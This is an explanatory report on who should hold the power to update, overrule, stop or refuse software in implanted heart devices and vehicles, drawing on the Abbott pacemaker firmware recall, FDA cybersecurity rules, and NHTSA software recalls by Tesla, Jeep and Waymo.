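# Who Should Hold Override Authority over Safety-Critical AI in Bodies and Infrastructure

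## The powers over an embedded AI and who could hold them

Override authority is the power to change, overrule or stop an automated system, based on law, technical access or both. In 2017, the US medical device maker Abbott released corrected software for 465,000 implanted pacemakers. Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes (American Hospital Association, 2017). According to a filing with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the robotaxi company Waymo corrected the software of 3,871 driverless cars in June 2026 and updated all of them within two weeks. It had no owners to notify because it owns every car (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

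Software that acts on its own now runs in heart and brain implants, insulin pumps, cars, buses and power equipment. Some of it follows fixed rules, and some is AI, meaning software that interprets sensor data and chooses an action without waiting for a person. Faults turn up after sale in both, so somebody needs access to correct them, and anyone with that access can also break the device. The 2017 pacemaker update involved no AI, but it relied on a division of powers in which the company writes the software, the clinic installs it, and the patient may decline. The designer of an AI implant also has to decide who holds each of these powers.

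A key is the technical means of using a power over a device, such as a signing credential, a clinic's programmer, a password or a physical switch. A key-holding arrangement is the full allocation of who can update, adjust, stop or refuse, and under what conditions.

### Five powers

- Issuing an update means writing new software and releasing it for a device. In practice this nearly always falls to the manufacturer, which has the source code.
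- Installing an update means getting the new software to run on a particular device. Abbott's products show how far this can come apart from issuing. In January 2017 the company's patch for its bedside heart monitor uploaded itself automatically, as the Star Tribune's *Abbott Labs rolls out patch for St. Jude-made pacemakers* reported, while the pacemaker patch that followed in August needed a clinic. The same company issued both.
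- Adjusting or overruling means changing a setting, or replacing the system's decision with one's own, while the system keeps running. A driver does it by taking the wheel.
- Stopping means switching the automation off or taking the device out of service. It is not always the safe choice: some patients' hearts depend on the pacemaker, and a car that halts in a live traffic lane is a hazard.
- Refusing means declining any of the other four.

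Unlike the other powers, refusal often needs no Key. A patient who has to visit a clinic for an update can refuse by staying home. If the update arrives over a wireless network (an over-the-air update), the patient can refuse only if the designer built in a way to do so or the law requires one. A robotaxi passenger can decline the ride but can refuse little else.

### Authority, access and responsibility

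"Holding" a power can mean that a party is legally entitled to use it, has the Key, or answers for the harm when something goes wrong. California's rules for driverless vehicles divide these among different parties. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the rules in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

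According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials may declare an area off limits to driverless vehicles. They have no Key to the fleet, so they send the order electronically to the manufacturer, which must direct its vehicles out of the area within two minutes. The police also notify the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The DMV doesn't control the cars directly, but as the company's regulator it can restrict fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. First responders do get a Key, because the company must give them access to a manual override, but it works only on the car in front of them.

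The officials' authority therefore depends on the manufacturer acting within its two minutes. A company that ignores the order risks losing its permit, which is a more serious threat than an ordinary traffic notice. Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, doubted that a fine of several hundred dollars means much to a big company, though he saw some validity in the argument that keeping a count of violations might be motive enough.

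Responsibility can also fall on a party that was not at the controls. In April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. McGee could have overruled the car with the steering wheel or brake pedal, but the jury still assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to him. Tesla's share came to over $42 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and an appeal was expected, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*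 (2026). The verdict does not bind other courts, but it counts against the assumption that a company hands over all responsibility when it gives the human a way to overrule the system.

### Four candidate holders

The manufacturer wrote the software, sees data from the whole fleet and can usually correct a fault soonest. For internet-capable medical devices, a US statute also requires the manufacturer to offer patches on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical weaknesses, according to the Food and Drug Administration's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). But a manufacturer's faulty update can also reach the whole fleet. In October 2025 a faulty over-the-air update left up to 24,238 Jeep Wrangler plug-in hybrids liable to lose drive power on the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) lists more than 200 complaints to the regulator, though the company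 knew of no accidents or injuries at the time. The Jeep software had no AI in it, but an AI fleet can receive updates through the same kind of channel.

The user or owner lives with the result. The main reason to leave them at least the power to refuse is autonomy, a person's say over their own body and property. However, few patients can judge a patch to firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's basic functions. The FDA advises manufacturers to fit security tasks to what each type of user can do, and to write for patients and caregivers who may have little technical knowledge. The case for letting owners refuse is weaker for vehicles, because someone who declines a fix to their car's brakes also puts other people at risk, while someone who declines a fix to their own pacemaker mostly risks their own life.

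Clinicians know the particular patient. The medical advisory board quoted in CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) asked them to weigh the patient's dependence on pacing, the age of the device and the patient's own preference, which an update server cannot do. More recently, Walter's *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* reported that another manufacturer gave physicians instructions in March 2026 for upgrading its pacemakers. For vehicles and power equipment, the equivalent is the operator, the organisation that runs the system day to day, such as a bus company, robotaxi service or power plant.

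Clinics work one device at a time, however, and insiders can abuse their access. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) describes a hospital that suspected a physician, then facing a malpractice suit, of tampering with a life-critical device. The manufacturer found that someone had wiped the evidence of patient care, but it could not establish who, when or why because the device had no reliable way of preserving such evidence. Nobody showed that the physician did it. Without a record of how a power over a device is used, it is hard to hold any party accountable for using it.

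A regulator has no product to sell and can bind every manufacturer at once. It also hears directly from the public. NHTSA telephoned the Jeep's maker about the complaints on the same day that the company opened its own investigation. But regulators tend to act late, and they rarely have a Key. Waymo finished correcting a fault in how its cars behave around school buses on 17 November 2025 and filed its recall report on 10 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (A recall is a formal correction of a defective product and may be a software update that doesn't require returning the product.) Giving the regulator a Key might let it act sooner, but losing a single credential that worked on every make of car or implant would be exceptionally dangerous.

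One company can occupy several of these positions. Waymo develops the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service, so it lacks the checks that a separate owner or operator might supply. The remaining checks come from public authorities.

### How a device recognises an authorised command

A pacemaker that receives a radio message needs to authenticate it and check that it is authorised. Authentication establishes whether the message comes from the sender it names and has arrived unaltered, while authorisation establishes whether that sender may do what the message asks. A hospital visitor with a genuine identity card, for example, can be authenticated but is not authorised to enter the operating theatre. Abbott's 2017 update dealt with both by requiring any equipment that tries to communicate with an updated pacemaker to show authorisation, according to the FDA notice reprinted in BioSpace's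 *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017).

A signed update is software carrying a cryptographic mark that lets the device check who issued it and that nobody has altered it. The usual method works like this:

1. The manufacturer runs the finished software through a mathematical function that reduces it to a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the software produces a different fingerprint.
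2. It combines the fingerprint with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature, and sends the software and signature out together.
3. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. It computes the fingerprint afresh and tests whether the signature fits.
4. If the signature does not fit, the device refuses the update.

Since the device stores only the public key, a thief who takes one apart cannot use what they find to sign software for the others. The FDA recommends more generally that breaking into one device should never reveal the keys to the rest, so a manufacturer should not store a master key on the device or derive keys from serial numbers. It also recommends signing the version number, because an old release with a known weakness still has a genuine signature, and without a version check an attacker could reinstall it.

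A signature check verifies where software came from but not whether the software is any good, so it would not have stopped the faulty Jeep update, which came from the Jeep's own maker. The signing credential is the most concentrated Key in most arrangements, because whoever controls it, honestly or not, can issue software that every device will accept.

Least privilege, the rule that each party gets only the access its task requires, limits the damage a stolen lesser Key can do. In the FDA's example, a criminal who has stolen a patient's credential should still be unable to change a medication dose or open the maintenance functions, because those belong to the clinician and the manufacturer. For commands that could cause harm if the electronic check failed, the agency suggests also requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, which would stop a remote attacker who has the right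 password. The agency also wants devices to deny anything not expressly permitted. This is sound security, but it can block an ambulance crew that has no credentials and whose patient is unconscious.

### What AI changes

The power to overrule an AI system is useful only if the person who holds it finds out in time, and AI systems do a great deal between human decisions. A closed-loop device, which measures the body and adjusts its own treatment, may make many adjustments between clinic visits. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving after a committee met the next day. The committee had the authority and access it needed, but it met too late to keep those cars out of the lanes.

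An update can also change behaviour in situations its developers were not checking. Waymo's cars already had features meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. By the company's account to NHTSA, these caused no problems with school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were blocking it, and the cars drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A reviewer with a list of the changes would have read about prediction and had no obvious reason to test how the cars behaved around school buses.

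Conventional software can also behave unexpectedly, as it did in the Jeep case, so this is a difference of degree. It still affects who checks what. The FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone as unlikely to affect cybersecurity. That is reasonable for cybersecurity, but someone else has to check what the new algorithm will do to the patient.

A single fault can also affect many machines at once, as the August release did on 3,067 Waymo systems. Simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same number of separate ones, because people plan their backups for one failure at a time. The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse "multi-patient harm" separately, and gives the example of bedside monitors that all restart at once on a ward with too few staff to watch every patient.

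### Six tests

We can compare key-holding arrangements using six tests, but these tests conflict. For example, if the manufacturer can push software straight to every device, corrections are fast and reach nearly everyone, but consent is weaker and a single error spreads widely.

1. Speed of correction is the time from the discovery of a fault to the moment a fix is running. Issuing a patch does not stop this clock; installing it does.
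2. Share of devices reached is the proportion that actually receive the fix. The FDA wants manufacturers to state the rate at which they can deliver updates, and to reassess the risk for devices still running older versions.
3. Harm if one holder errs or is compromised depends on how many devices one party can affect and on the worst command it can give. For the Jeep update the first number was 24,238, and the worst result was a car losing power in traffic.
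4. Consent asks whether the person whose body or property is at stake has a say before the change, and whether a refusal holds. This is the test that protects autonomy.
5. Access in an emergency asks whether people without the usual credentials can reach or stop the device when a life is at risk. California's rules put one number on this for cars: the company must answer a first responder's call within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV.
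6. Continuity asks what still works if a holder disappears, whether through bankruptcy, an attack or end of support, the date after which a manufacturer no longer supplies updates or repairs. The disappearance can be brief. After a cybersecurity incident in August 2026, a network disruption at Boston Scientific affected the activation of remote monitoring for heart implants, and the company announced on 8 September that it had restored the service, in Boston Scientific's *Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026). An implant may stay in the body for years, so the test has to cover a manufacturer that never comes back.

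## Installing safety updates on implanted heart devices

Abbott's 2017 pacemaker update is an unusually well-documented case of a company correcting software inside people's bodies, because Abbott later published how many patients had received it and how often it went wrong. The update involved no AI, but updates to an AI implant would have to reach patients in much the same way, and doctors would also have to weigh the small, measurable risk of installing an update against the risk of going without it, which nobody can measure.

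### From a short-seller's report to a recall

Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, made the weaknesses public in a report in August 2016. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) explains that the report concerned heart devices from St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought the following January, and relied on research by the security company MedSec. St. Jude disputed the findings and sued for defamation in a federal court in Minnesota, according to The Washington Times (2017). For more than four months, patients heard from two companies with opposing financial interests in whether the devices looked safe.

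On 9 January 2017, the FDA confirmed that weaknesses in the Merlin@home transmitter, the bedside monitor that reads the implant and sends the data to the patient's doctor, could give an unauthorised person access to the implant. In the notice, which Payne reprinted in *Class 1 Recall* (2017), the agency said this could rapidly drain the battery or cause inappropriate pacing or shocks, but it had no reports of anyone being harmed. Abbott released a patch for the monitor the same day, which installed automatically as long as patients kept the monitor plugged in and connected.

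The FDA did not approve new firmware for the pacemakers themselves until 23 August 2017. Abbott released it six days later as a recall of 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The worldwide total was about three-quarters of a million, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*. This time the FDA listed the possible harms as rapid battery depletion or inappropriate pacing, and again it knew of no case of either. According to Mezher, the firmware makes outside equipment show authorisation, limits the commands that the pacemaker can receive by radio and stops it sending unencrypted data. The FDA and Abbott advised against replacing the pacemakers as a precaution.

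In April 2018 Abbott extended the update to 11 families of implanted defibrillators, as Mulero reported in *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators* (2018). Defibrillators can pace the heart like pacemakers, but they also deliver shocks to stop dangerously fast rhythms, so the FDA's list of possible harms included inappropriate shocks. The same release also dealt with an unrelated battery defect. Healthcare Innovation's *FDA Safety Communication* (2018) reports that lithium deposits could drain some of these batteries within a day to a few weeks, and that the new firmware makes the device vibrate when it detects the problem.

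Two older defibrillator families, Current and Promote, could not accept the firmware. Abbott gave doctors the option of permanently switching off the radio in these devices. Dick Cheney's doctors disabled his implant's wireless features in 2007, when he was US vice-president, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*. Switching off the radio also ends remote monitoring by radio, and Abbott's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2018) advised against disabling the radio for most patients.

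The monitor patch came less than five months after the Muddy Waters report, the pacemaker patch a year after it, and the defibrillator patch about twenty months after it. Some patients waited longer because of where they lived. Clinics in Australia and New Zealand, which had 20,000 to 30,000 of the pacemakers, were not due to get the firmware until December 2017, according to CSANZ's *Software upgrade info* (2017).

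It is hard to tell whether going public sped any of this up. Woods and colleagues accept that immediate disclosure often prompts a quick fix, but they warn that it can also start a race between defenders and attackers. They prefer coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the manufacturer first and the two agree on how to publish. They cite Jay Radcliffe of the security firm Rapid7, who found a flaw in Johnson & Johnson's Animas insulin pumps. The company had recently drafted a policy inviting such reports, and it worked with Radcliffe to plan a response, inform patients and physicians, and keep the FDA up to date. That case was easier because the investigation rated the safety risk as low, and it depended on a manufacturer willing to listen. St. Jude sued Muddy Waters, though a company has little reason to cooperate with a short-seller.

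### Why the patient has to come in

The pacemaker firmware could not reach patients the way the monitor patch did. Abbott's letters to doctors describe the procedure, first in Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017) and then in the 2018 notice on defibrillators:

1. An Abbott representative loads new software onto the clinic's programmer, the machine that reads and adjusts implants.
2. The clinician reads the patient's device and prints or notes its settings, in case the update loses them. The programmer displays an alert that an update is available.
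3. The physician confirms the update. The programmer sends the firmware through a wand, which has to stay over the implant until the download finishes, in about three minutes.
4. During the download the implant runs in backup mode, pacing at a fixed 67 beats per minute. A pacemaker keeps its essential life-sustaining features. A defibrillator cannot deliver a shock.
5. The clinician reads the device again and checks that the old settings have returned and, in a defibrillator, that shock therapy is back on.

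Abbott told doctors to expect pacing to pause for one to three seconds when an implanted defibrillator's update starts, and to have an external defibrillator at hand. If the device programmer detects a fast heart rate, it does not offer the update, because the patient may be about to need a shock. For patients whose hearts depend on the pacemaker, Abbott and the FDA suggested updating at a facility that could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device.

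The clinic visit brings the wand close enough to deliver the software and puts trained staff beside the patient while the implant is not fully working. A new implant could be designed to receive firmware through a home monitor instead of a wand, but that would make it harder to refuse an update or notice a failure. Having trained staff present is the better reason to keep the clinic involved, particularly for defibrillators.

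Backup modes can also be dangerous. The cardiology abstract *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (2025) reports that Boston Scientific announced in 2021 that a battery fault could trigger the Safety Mode of its Ingenio pacemakers. Two years later the company said that this mode might pause pacing for about 20 seconds and that three pacemaker-dependent patients had died. The deaths aren't evidence about the risk of Abbott's update, because a battery fault rather than an update triggered Safety Mode, and Abbott's backup mode works differently. But they show that a manufacturer has to test the backup mode as carefully as the main program.

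The last step of the procedure would be less informative for an AI implant. If the update replaces a model that determines when and how to treat, the treatment can change even if every setting is restored.

### A quarter updated in two years

Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that physicians worldwide had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators by that November. Abbott estimated that about 25% of its active devices had the new firmware as of September. The company reported rates of 0.032% for complications of any type and 0.004% for further surgery.

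If 406,000 is a quarter, there were about 1.6 million active devices, and about 1.2 million of them had not had the update. Applying Abbott's rates to those devices gives a rough price for finishing the job:

| Outcome | Abbott's rate | Cases in 406,000 updates | Expected in the other 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 0.032% | about 130 | about 390 |
| Discomfort from backup pacing | 0.020% | about 81 | about 244 |
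| Minor harm, such as dizziness | 0.007% | about 28 | about 85 |
| Major harm, such as fainting | 0.0002% | about 1 | about 2 |
| Further surgery | 0.004% | about 16 | about 49 |

Several things could change these totals. Some of the operations happened because an existing hardware fault left a defibrillator stuck in backup mode. Abbott expected new programmer software to avoid this and cut the surgery rate to 0.002%, which would reduce the 49 operations to about 24. The mix of devices also matters, because complications were more common in pacemakers (0.050%) than in defibrillators (0.011%). Abbott did not say whether its count of active devices included those that already had the new firmware when they shipped, or older models that could never take it. If it did, fewer than 1.2 million patients could still have benefited from the update.

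The complication rates may also leave out some problems. In August 2017 Abbott told doctors to expect an incomplete update in 0.161% of cases, based on its earlier firmware. In April 2018 it reported about 0.62%, nearly four times as many. Those devices stayed in backup mode until Abbott's technical staff intervened, and then either took the new firmware or returned to the old. The 2019 complication figures evidently exclude most of these cases, since the total for all complications is only a twentieth as large. At 0.62%, updating the remaining devices would leave about 7,500 patients in backup mode until Abbott helped the clinic fix the problem. The manufacturer therefore has to staff a helpline even when clinics install the updates.

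The discomfort figures also disagree, with Abbott's 2018 rate of 0.14% seven times the 2019 figure. Adding defibrillators to the count can explain only part of the drop, so either later updates went more smoothly or clinics stopped reporting mild symptoms. The surgery figure is probably more reliable because an operation is hard to overlook.

### Why most patients did not have it

The largest study of who went ahead is by Saxon and colleagues, in the journal *Circulation* in 2018. It covered 10,854 patients with the affected pacemakers, and a quarter of them had the update, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?*. Woods and colleagues add that the study found no pacing failures. In a Canadian study of 155 patients, only 3.9% went ahead, which is six people. (That figure appears to come from Baranchuk, Alexander and colleagues (2018), in *Pacemaker Cybersecurity*,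 an account of one centre's experience.)

Younger patients, men and people with more recent implants were the most likely to accept the update. Alexander and colleagues, who reviewed both studies, suggested that these patients face more years of exposure to a possible attack. That would be a sensible way to decide, because a patient whose battery is nearly flat will soon need a new device anyway. Any pacemaker made since 28 August 2017 comes with the firmware loaded, so that patient can wait for it without needing an additional operation.

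Low uptake does not mean that three-quarters of patients considered the update and refused it. Fox Business reported in October 2017 that neither the cardiology department at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell Medical Center nor Hartford Hospital in Connecticut was recommending the update. John Mandrola, a heart-rhythm specialist in Louisville, Kentucky, said he would discuss it only if a patient asked. One patient who called him accepted his advice against it. John Lando, a retired communications worker in New York State, thought an attack unlikely but had the update anyway, which took minutes.

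In practice, doctors often held the power to refuse. Patients cannot accept or decline an update they never hear about, so the uptake figures mix patients' decisions with those of their clinics. Even informed patients may follow their doctor's lead. In an experiment with 2,666 people, Tully and Votipka found that the choice of a connected pacemaker depended on existing trust in physicians and on how the risk was framed.

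### Weighing a known risk against an unknown one

According to Abbott's figures, a patient who gets the update has about a 1 in 3,100 chance of any complication and a 1 in 25,000 chance of needing another operation. Counting only the risk of surgery, the update is worth installing if the patient's chance, over the device's remaining life, of a cyberattack at least as harmful as an operation is greater than 1 in 25,000. That threshold equals about 49 victims among 1.2 million patients.

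Nobody knows the chance that someone will hack a given patient's device. Steven Zweibel, who ran heart-rhythm services at Hartford Hospital, put the odds at one in a billion. At those odds the update would do more harm than good, but he was using a figure of speech, not an estimate from data. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA called the same weaknesses an "unacceptable" risk and cautioned doctors against assuming that the chance of hacking was too low to matter, but she gave no estimate either.

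No attack on a patient is on record, and the Department of Homeland Security judged that one would be highly complex and would need someone nearby. Both points favour the sceptical doctors. But the absence of past attacks is weak evidence about a future in which somebody acquires a motive. Attacks are also not independent accidents, because a person who has managed one can try again, while the failure rate of an update stays roughly the same.

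The update also had benefits unrelated to hacking. The defibrillator release included the battery alert, and a flat battery can kill a patient who needs a shock. In 2022 Qian, Channels and colleagues described a patient whose Abbott defibrillator had not been updated and gave inappropriate shocks. They explained that outdated firmware can let a backlog of events overload the device and reset it to a basic hardware mode, which makes unnecessary treatment more likely, and that newer firmware can prevent this. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and one of the seven co-authors worked for Abbott. But the doctors who declined the update in 2017 weighed it only against the risk of hacking, although old software can also malfunction without an attack.

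The official US notice, published by CISA, left physicians to weigh the risk of the update against the risk of an attack. Physicians know whether a patient would survive a few seconds without pacing, but they know much less about attackers. Zeitler and Kramer (2021) pointed out in *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?* that leaving disclosure to clinicians alone stretches their expertise in cybersecurity. A cardiologist in Hartford has no better access to threat intelligence than one in Louisville, so if each estimates the danger separately, their estimates will vary without being better informed.

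It would be better for the FDA and the security agencies to judge the threat and publish their assessment alongside the manufacturer's failure rates. The doctor would then adjust that assessment for the patient, and the patient would decide. The FDA moved some way towards this. In August 2017 it recommended that patients and doctors discuss the update at the next regular visit. By April 2018 it was recommending the defibrillator update for all eligible patients, and Abbott reported in November 2019 that the recommendation also applied to pacemakers. Three-quarters of the devices still did not have the update.

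### Other disclosures

Both St. Jude and Medtronic have had this problem. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviews all 18 cybersecurity communications that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. Five concerned heart implants or the equipment that serves them, three about St. Jude or Abbott devices and two about Medtronic's. The FDA had no reports of injuries or deaths from the problems described in any of the 18.

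The first Medtronic case, in October 2018, involved two models of the programmer used in clinics. They did not verify their private network connection before downloading updates, so an unauthorised person could have altered what the programmer did. Medtronic blocked the affected machines from its update network, leaving company representatives to deliver updates by USB stick, the other usual method. This is slower, but the block closed the insecure route without requiring changes to patients' implants.

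In March 2019 the FDA warned that the radio link between Medtronic's defibrillators and their programmers and home monitors had no encryption, authentication or authorisation. It advised keeping programmers on well-managed networks and using only home monitors that came from a healthcare provider. Unlike Abbott's patients in 2017, Medtronic's had no update to accept or decline when the warning came out.

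More recent news also covers devices other than implants. The last communication in Menon's review, from January 2025, concerned patient monitoring systems. In October 2025, Johnson & Johnson recalled devices over a cybersecurity risk, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Week in Review* (2025).

### What US law now requires

When Abbott extended its update in 2018, the FDA was still considering whether it needed new authority to make manufacturers build in the ability to patch, according to Mulero. Congress has since passed section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. It counts radio links and the magnetic link between an implant and a clinic's programmer,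 whether or not the manufacturer meant the device to go online.

The manufacturer of a cyber device has to do the following:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure;
- make patches available on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", or as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- supply a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in the software, including any from other companies.

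These duties apply when a manufacturer asks the FDA to authorise a device or a change that requires a new submission. An older implant may therefore not be covered until its manufacturer next has to file.

Under FDA guidance from February 2026, a thermometer that only reports temperature may justify a longer update cycle than a surgical robot, because an attack on it would probably do less harm. By that reasoning, a heart implant's cycle should be closer to the robot's. But updating an implant can harm the patient, while updating a thermometer is harmless. At Abbott's 2019 rates, updating 1.6 million implants every year would cause about 520 complications and 65 operations annually. A manufacturer that wants to patch an implant often has to make the installation safer first, or combine less urgent fixes so that patients need fewer visits.

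The rest of the guidance does not bind manufacturers, though they must still convince the FDA that a device is secure. Four recommendations directly concern who can change an implant.

Besides signed updates, the FDA wants manufacturers to protect the whole path the software travels. In its example, which closely resembles the Medtronic case, a company sends software from its server to a cardiac programmer in a clinic over networks the company does not control.

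Devices should return to older firmware only when absolutely necessary for safety, and they should log each return. Some devices left in backup mode by an incomplete Abbott update recovered by returning to the previous firmware, which an outright ban would have prevented. The FDA suggests that a manufacturer could sign a special authorisation for each exceptional return, which would keep control over these returns with the holder of the signing credential.

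To apply least privilege, the agency recommends separating access by role and suggests stronger authentication for service technicians, such as a second factor besides a password. An implant could also check for physical closeness, giving a clinic's programmer more access when it sends a short-range signal that a home monitor's hardware cannot produce. Abbott's wand similarly prevented anyone from installing the firmware from a distance.

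The FDA also asks manufacturers to record the proportion of known vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from finding a vulnerability to patching it, and the time from the patch's release to its complete installation in the field, "to the extent known". The St. Jude pacemakers got a patch about a year after the public report. Two years after the patch's release, when Abbott published its figures, about a quarter of its devices had been updated.

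Section 524B puts pressure on the manufacturer to shorten the first interval, but it requires only that the company make patches available. Schwartz said in 2017 that the FDA could not mandate that patients get the update, and section 524B does not oblige a clinic to offer one, so a manufacturer could comply fully and still have most of its devices running the old firmware.

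## Installing safety updates on vehicles

Each Abbott pacemaker needed a clinic visit to get new firmware, and two years later only about a quarter of the company's heart devices had been updated. A carmaker can send new software remotely to every car of a type. This delivers corrections much faster, but it also spreads mistakes much faster. In the United States, the company that made the mistake usually also decides that a recall is due and writes the first account of what went wrong.

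### A fault and its fix over the same link

By early April 2026, Tesla was releasing software version 2026.8.6 to customers' cars. On certain older cars, it could delay the rear camera image for up to 11 seconds after the car powered up, so a driver who went straight into reverse might see a blank screen. Tesla recalled 218,868 cars, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), which the regulator, NHTSA, published. The fault did not involve AI, but it is relevant here because Tesla also sends driver-assistance updates over the air.

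The faulty version almost certainly arrived over the air, although Tesla used the words "over-the-air" only for the fix. Every recalled car left the factory by 3 January 2024, more than two years before Tesla stopped "further release" of the version to its customer fleet. The cars must therefore have received it after sale, and workshops could not plausibly have installed it on more than 200,000 cars.

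The recall came late in the sequence of events:

1. On 10 April Tesla's firmware engineers learned that an engineering car running the new version had shown its camera image late. The company halted the release that day.
2. On 11 April it began sending out a corrected version, 2026.8.6.1.
3. From 13 to 24 April its engineers worked out which customers' cars the fault could affect.
4. On 27 April Tesla concluded that the cars had broken the federal standard on rear visibility, and decided on a recall.
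5. It planned to post letters to owners by 3 July, twelve weeks after the fix had started to reach their cars.

Tesla found 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might relate to the fault, and knew of no collisions. Halting the release partway presumably limited the number of cars affected, but customers were already driving with the fault when the company noticed it on one of its own test cars. The outcome was also mild partly because a driver without a camera image can still look over one shoulder. The faulty Jeep update of October 2025 reached about a ninth as many vehicles, but those could lose drive power on the road.

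The obvious protection against a faulty update is to send it to a small share of cars first and wait before sending it to the rest. But the wait has to be long enough for a rare fault to appear, and it delays any safety fix in the same release.

### How a recall works when the remedy is software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve software versions before manufacturers release them. The US process starts when someone concludes that a car already on the road is unsafe or violates a federal standard. In countries that apply the UN's vehicle rules, authorities get involved earlier.

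The maker normally decides whether a vehicle needs a recall. The camera case was simple because a standard sets out what the driver must see. Where no standard applies, the maker has to judge whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk, which leaves more room for disagreement. NHTSA can investigate, press the company to act and, if persuasion fails, order a recall. Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023 came after two months of meetings with the agency, and Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings even when it filed the recall.

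Once a maker has decided that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to notify the agency. Its report covers the number of vehicles recalled, the share with the defect, the danger the defect poses, the events that led to the decision, the remedy and the schedule for telling dealers and owners. Tesla, in its camera recall, and Waymo, in its recalls, put that share at 100% because every recalled car ran the same faulty software. When the defect is a badly made part, some recalled cars may not have it.

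A maker can file a recall before it has a remedy or long after the remedy has gone out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025, although it had already replaced that software with a release dated 7 November 2024. Such a recall still puts the fault on the public record and gives the regulator something to reopen if the fix turns out to be poor.

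After the filing, the agency can mostly only make demands and impose penalties. In its 2025 acknowledgement, NHTSA reminded Waymo that a maker may not sell a vehicle with a reported defect until it fixes the defect, and that it must file eight consecutive quarterly progress reports. The sales ban has less force against a company that sells rides. The agency can also require documents and data, and it can fine a company that delays. Ford paid a $165 million penalty after NHTSA found that it had been too slow to recall cars with faulty rear cameras, according to Quartz (2026). If NHTSA doubts a remedy, it can open a recall query to investigate whether the fix worked. It has no Key to any of these fleets, so it cannot send or withdraw an update.

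Owners have the fewest duties. The maker must write to them and must not charge for the repair, but a private owner breaks no federal rule by ignoring the letter. For the camera fault, Tesla told owners they didn't need to do anything if their car already had the corrected software version or a later one.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

Waymo, which owns every car it recalls, issued a recall in June 2026 because its AI could drive cars at speed into freeway construction zones. This could happen because the AI did not recognise the zone or because it gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

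The first events were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. Despite those measures, on 18 May cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and dealt with the root causes.

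A second internal body, the Safety Board, took up the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo's report is dated 12 June (NHTSA, 2026). The company started updating the cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, all the vehicles capable of driving without a human had the new software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

The update therefore took 13 days from the first car to the last. The last car received it 21 days after the recall decision, 42 days after the Bay Area events, and 79 days after the first event in Phoenix. The speed-of-correction test starts when a fault is discovered, so the longer figures are fairer. Most of the time went on finding the causes and writing the software, which wireless delivery does not speed up.

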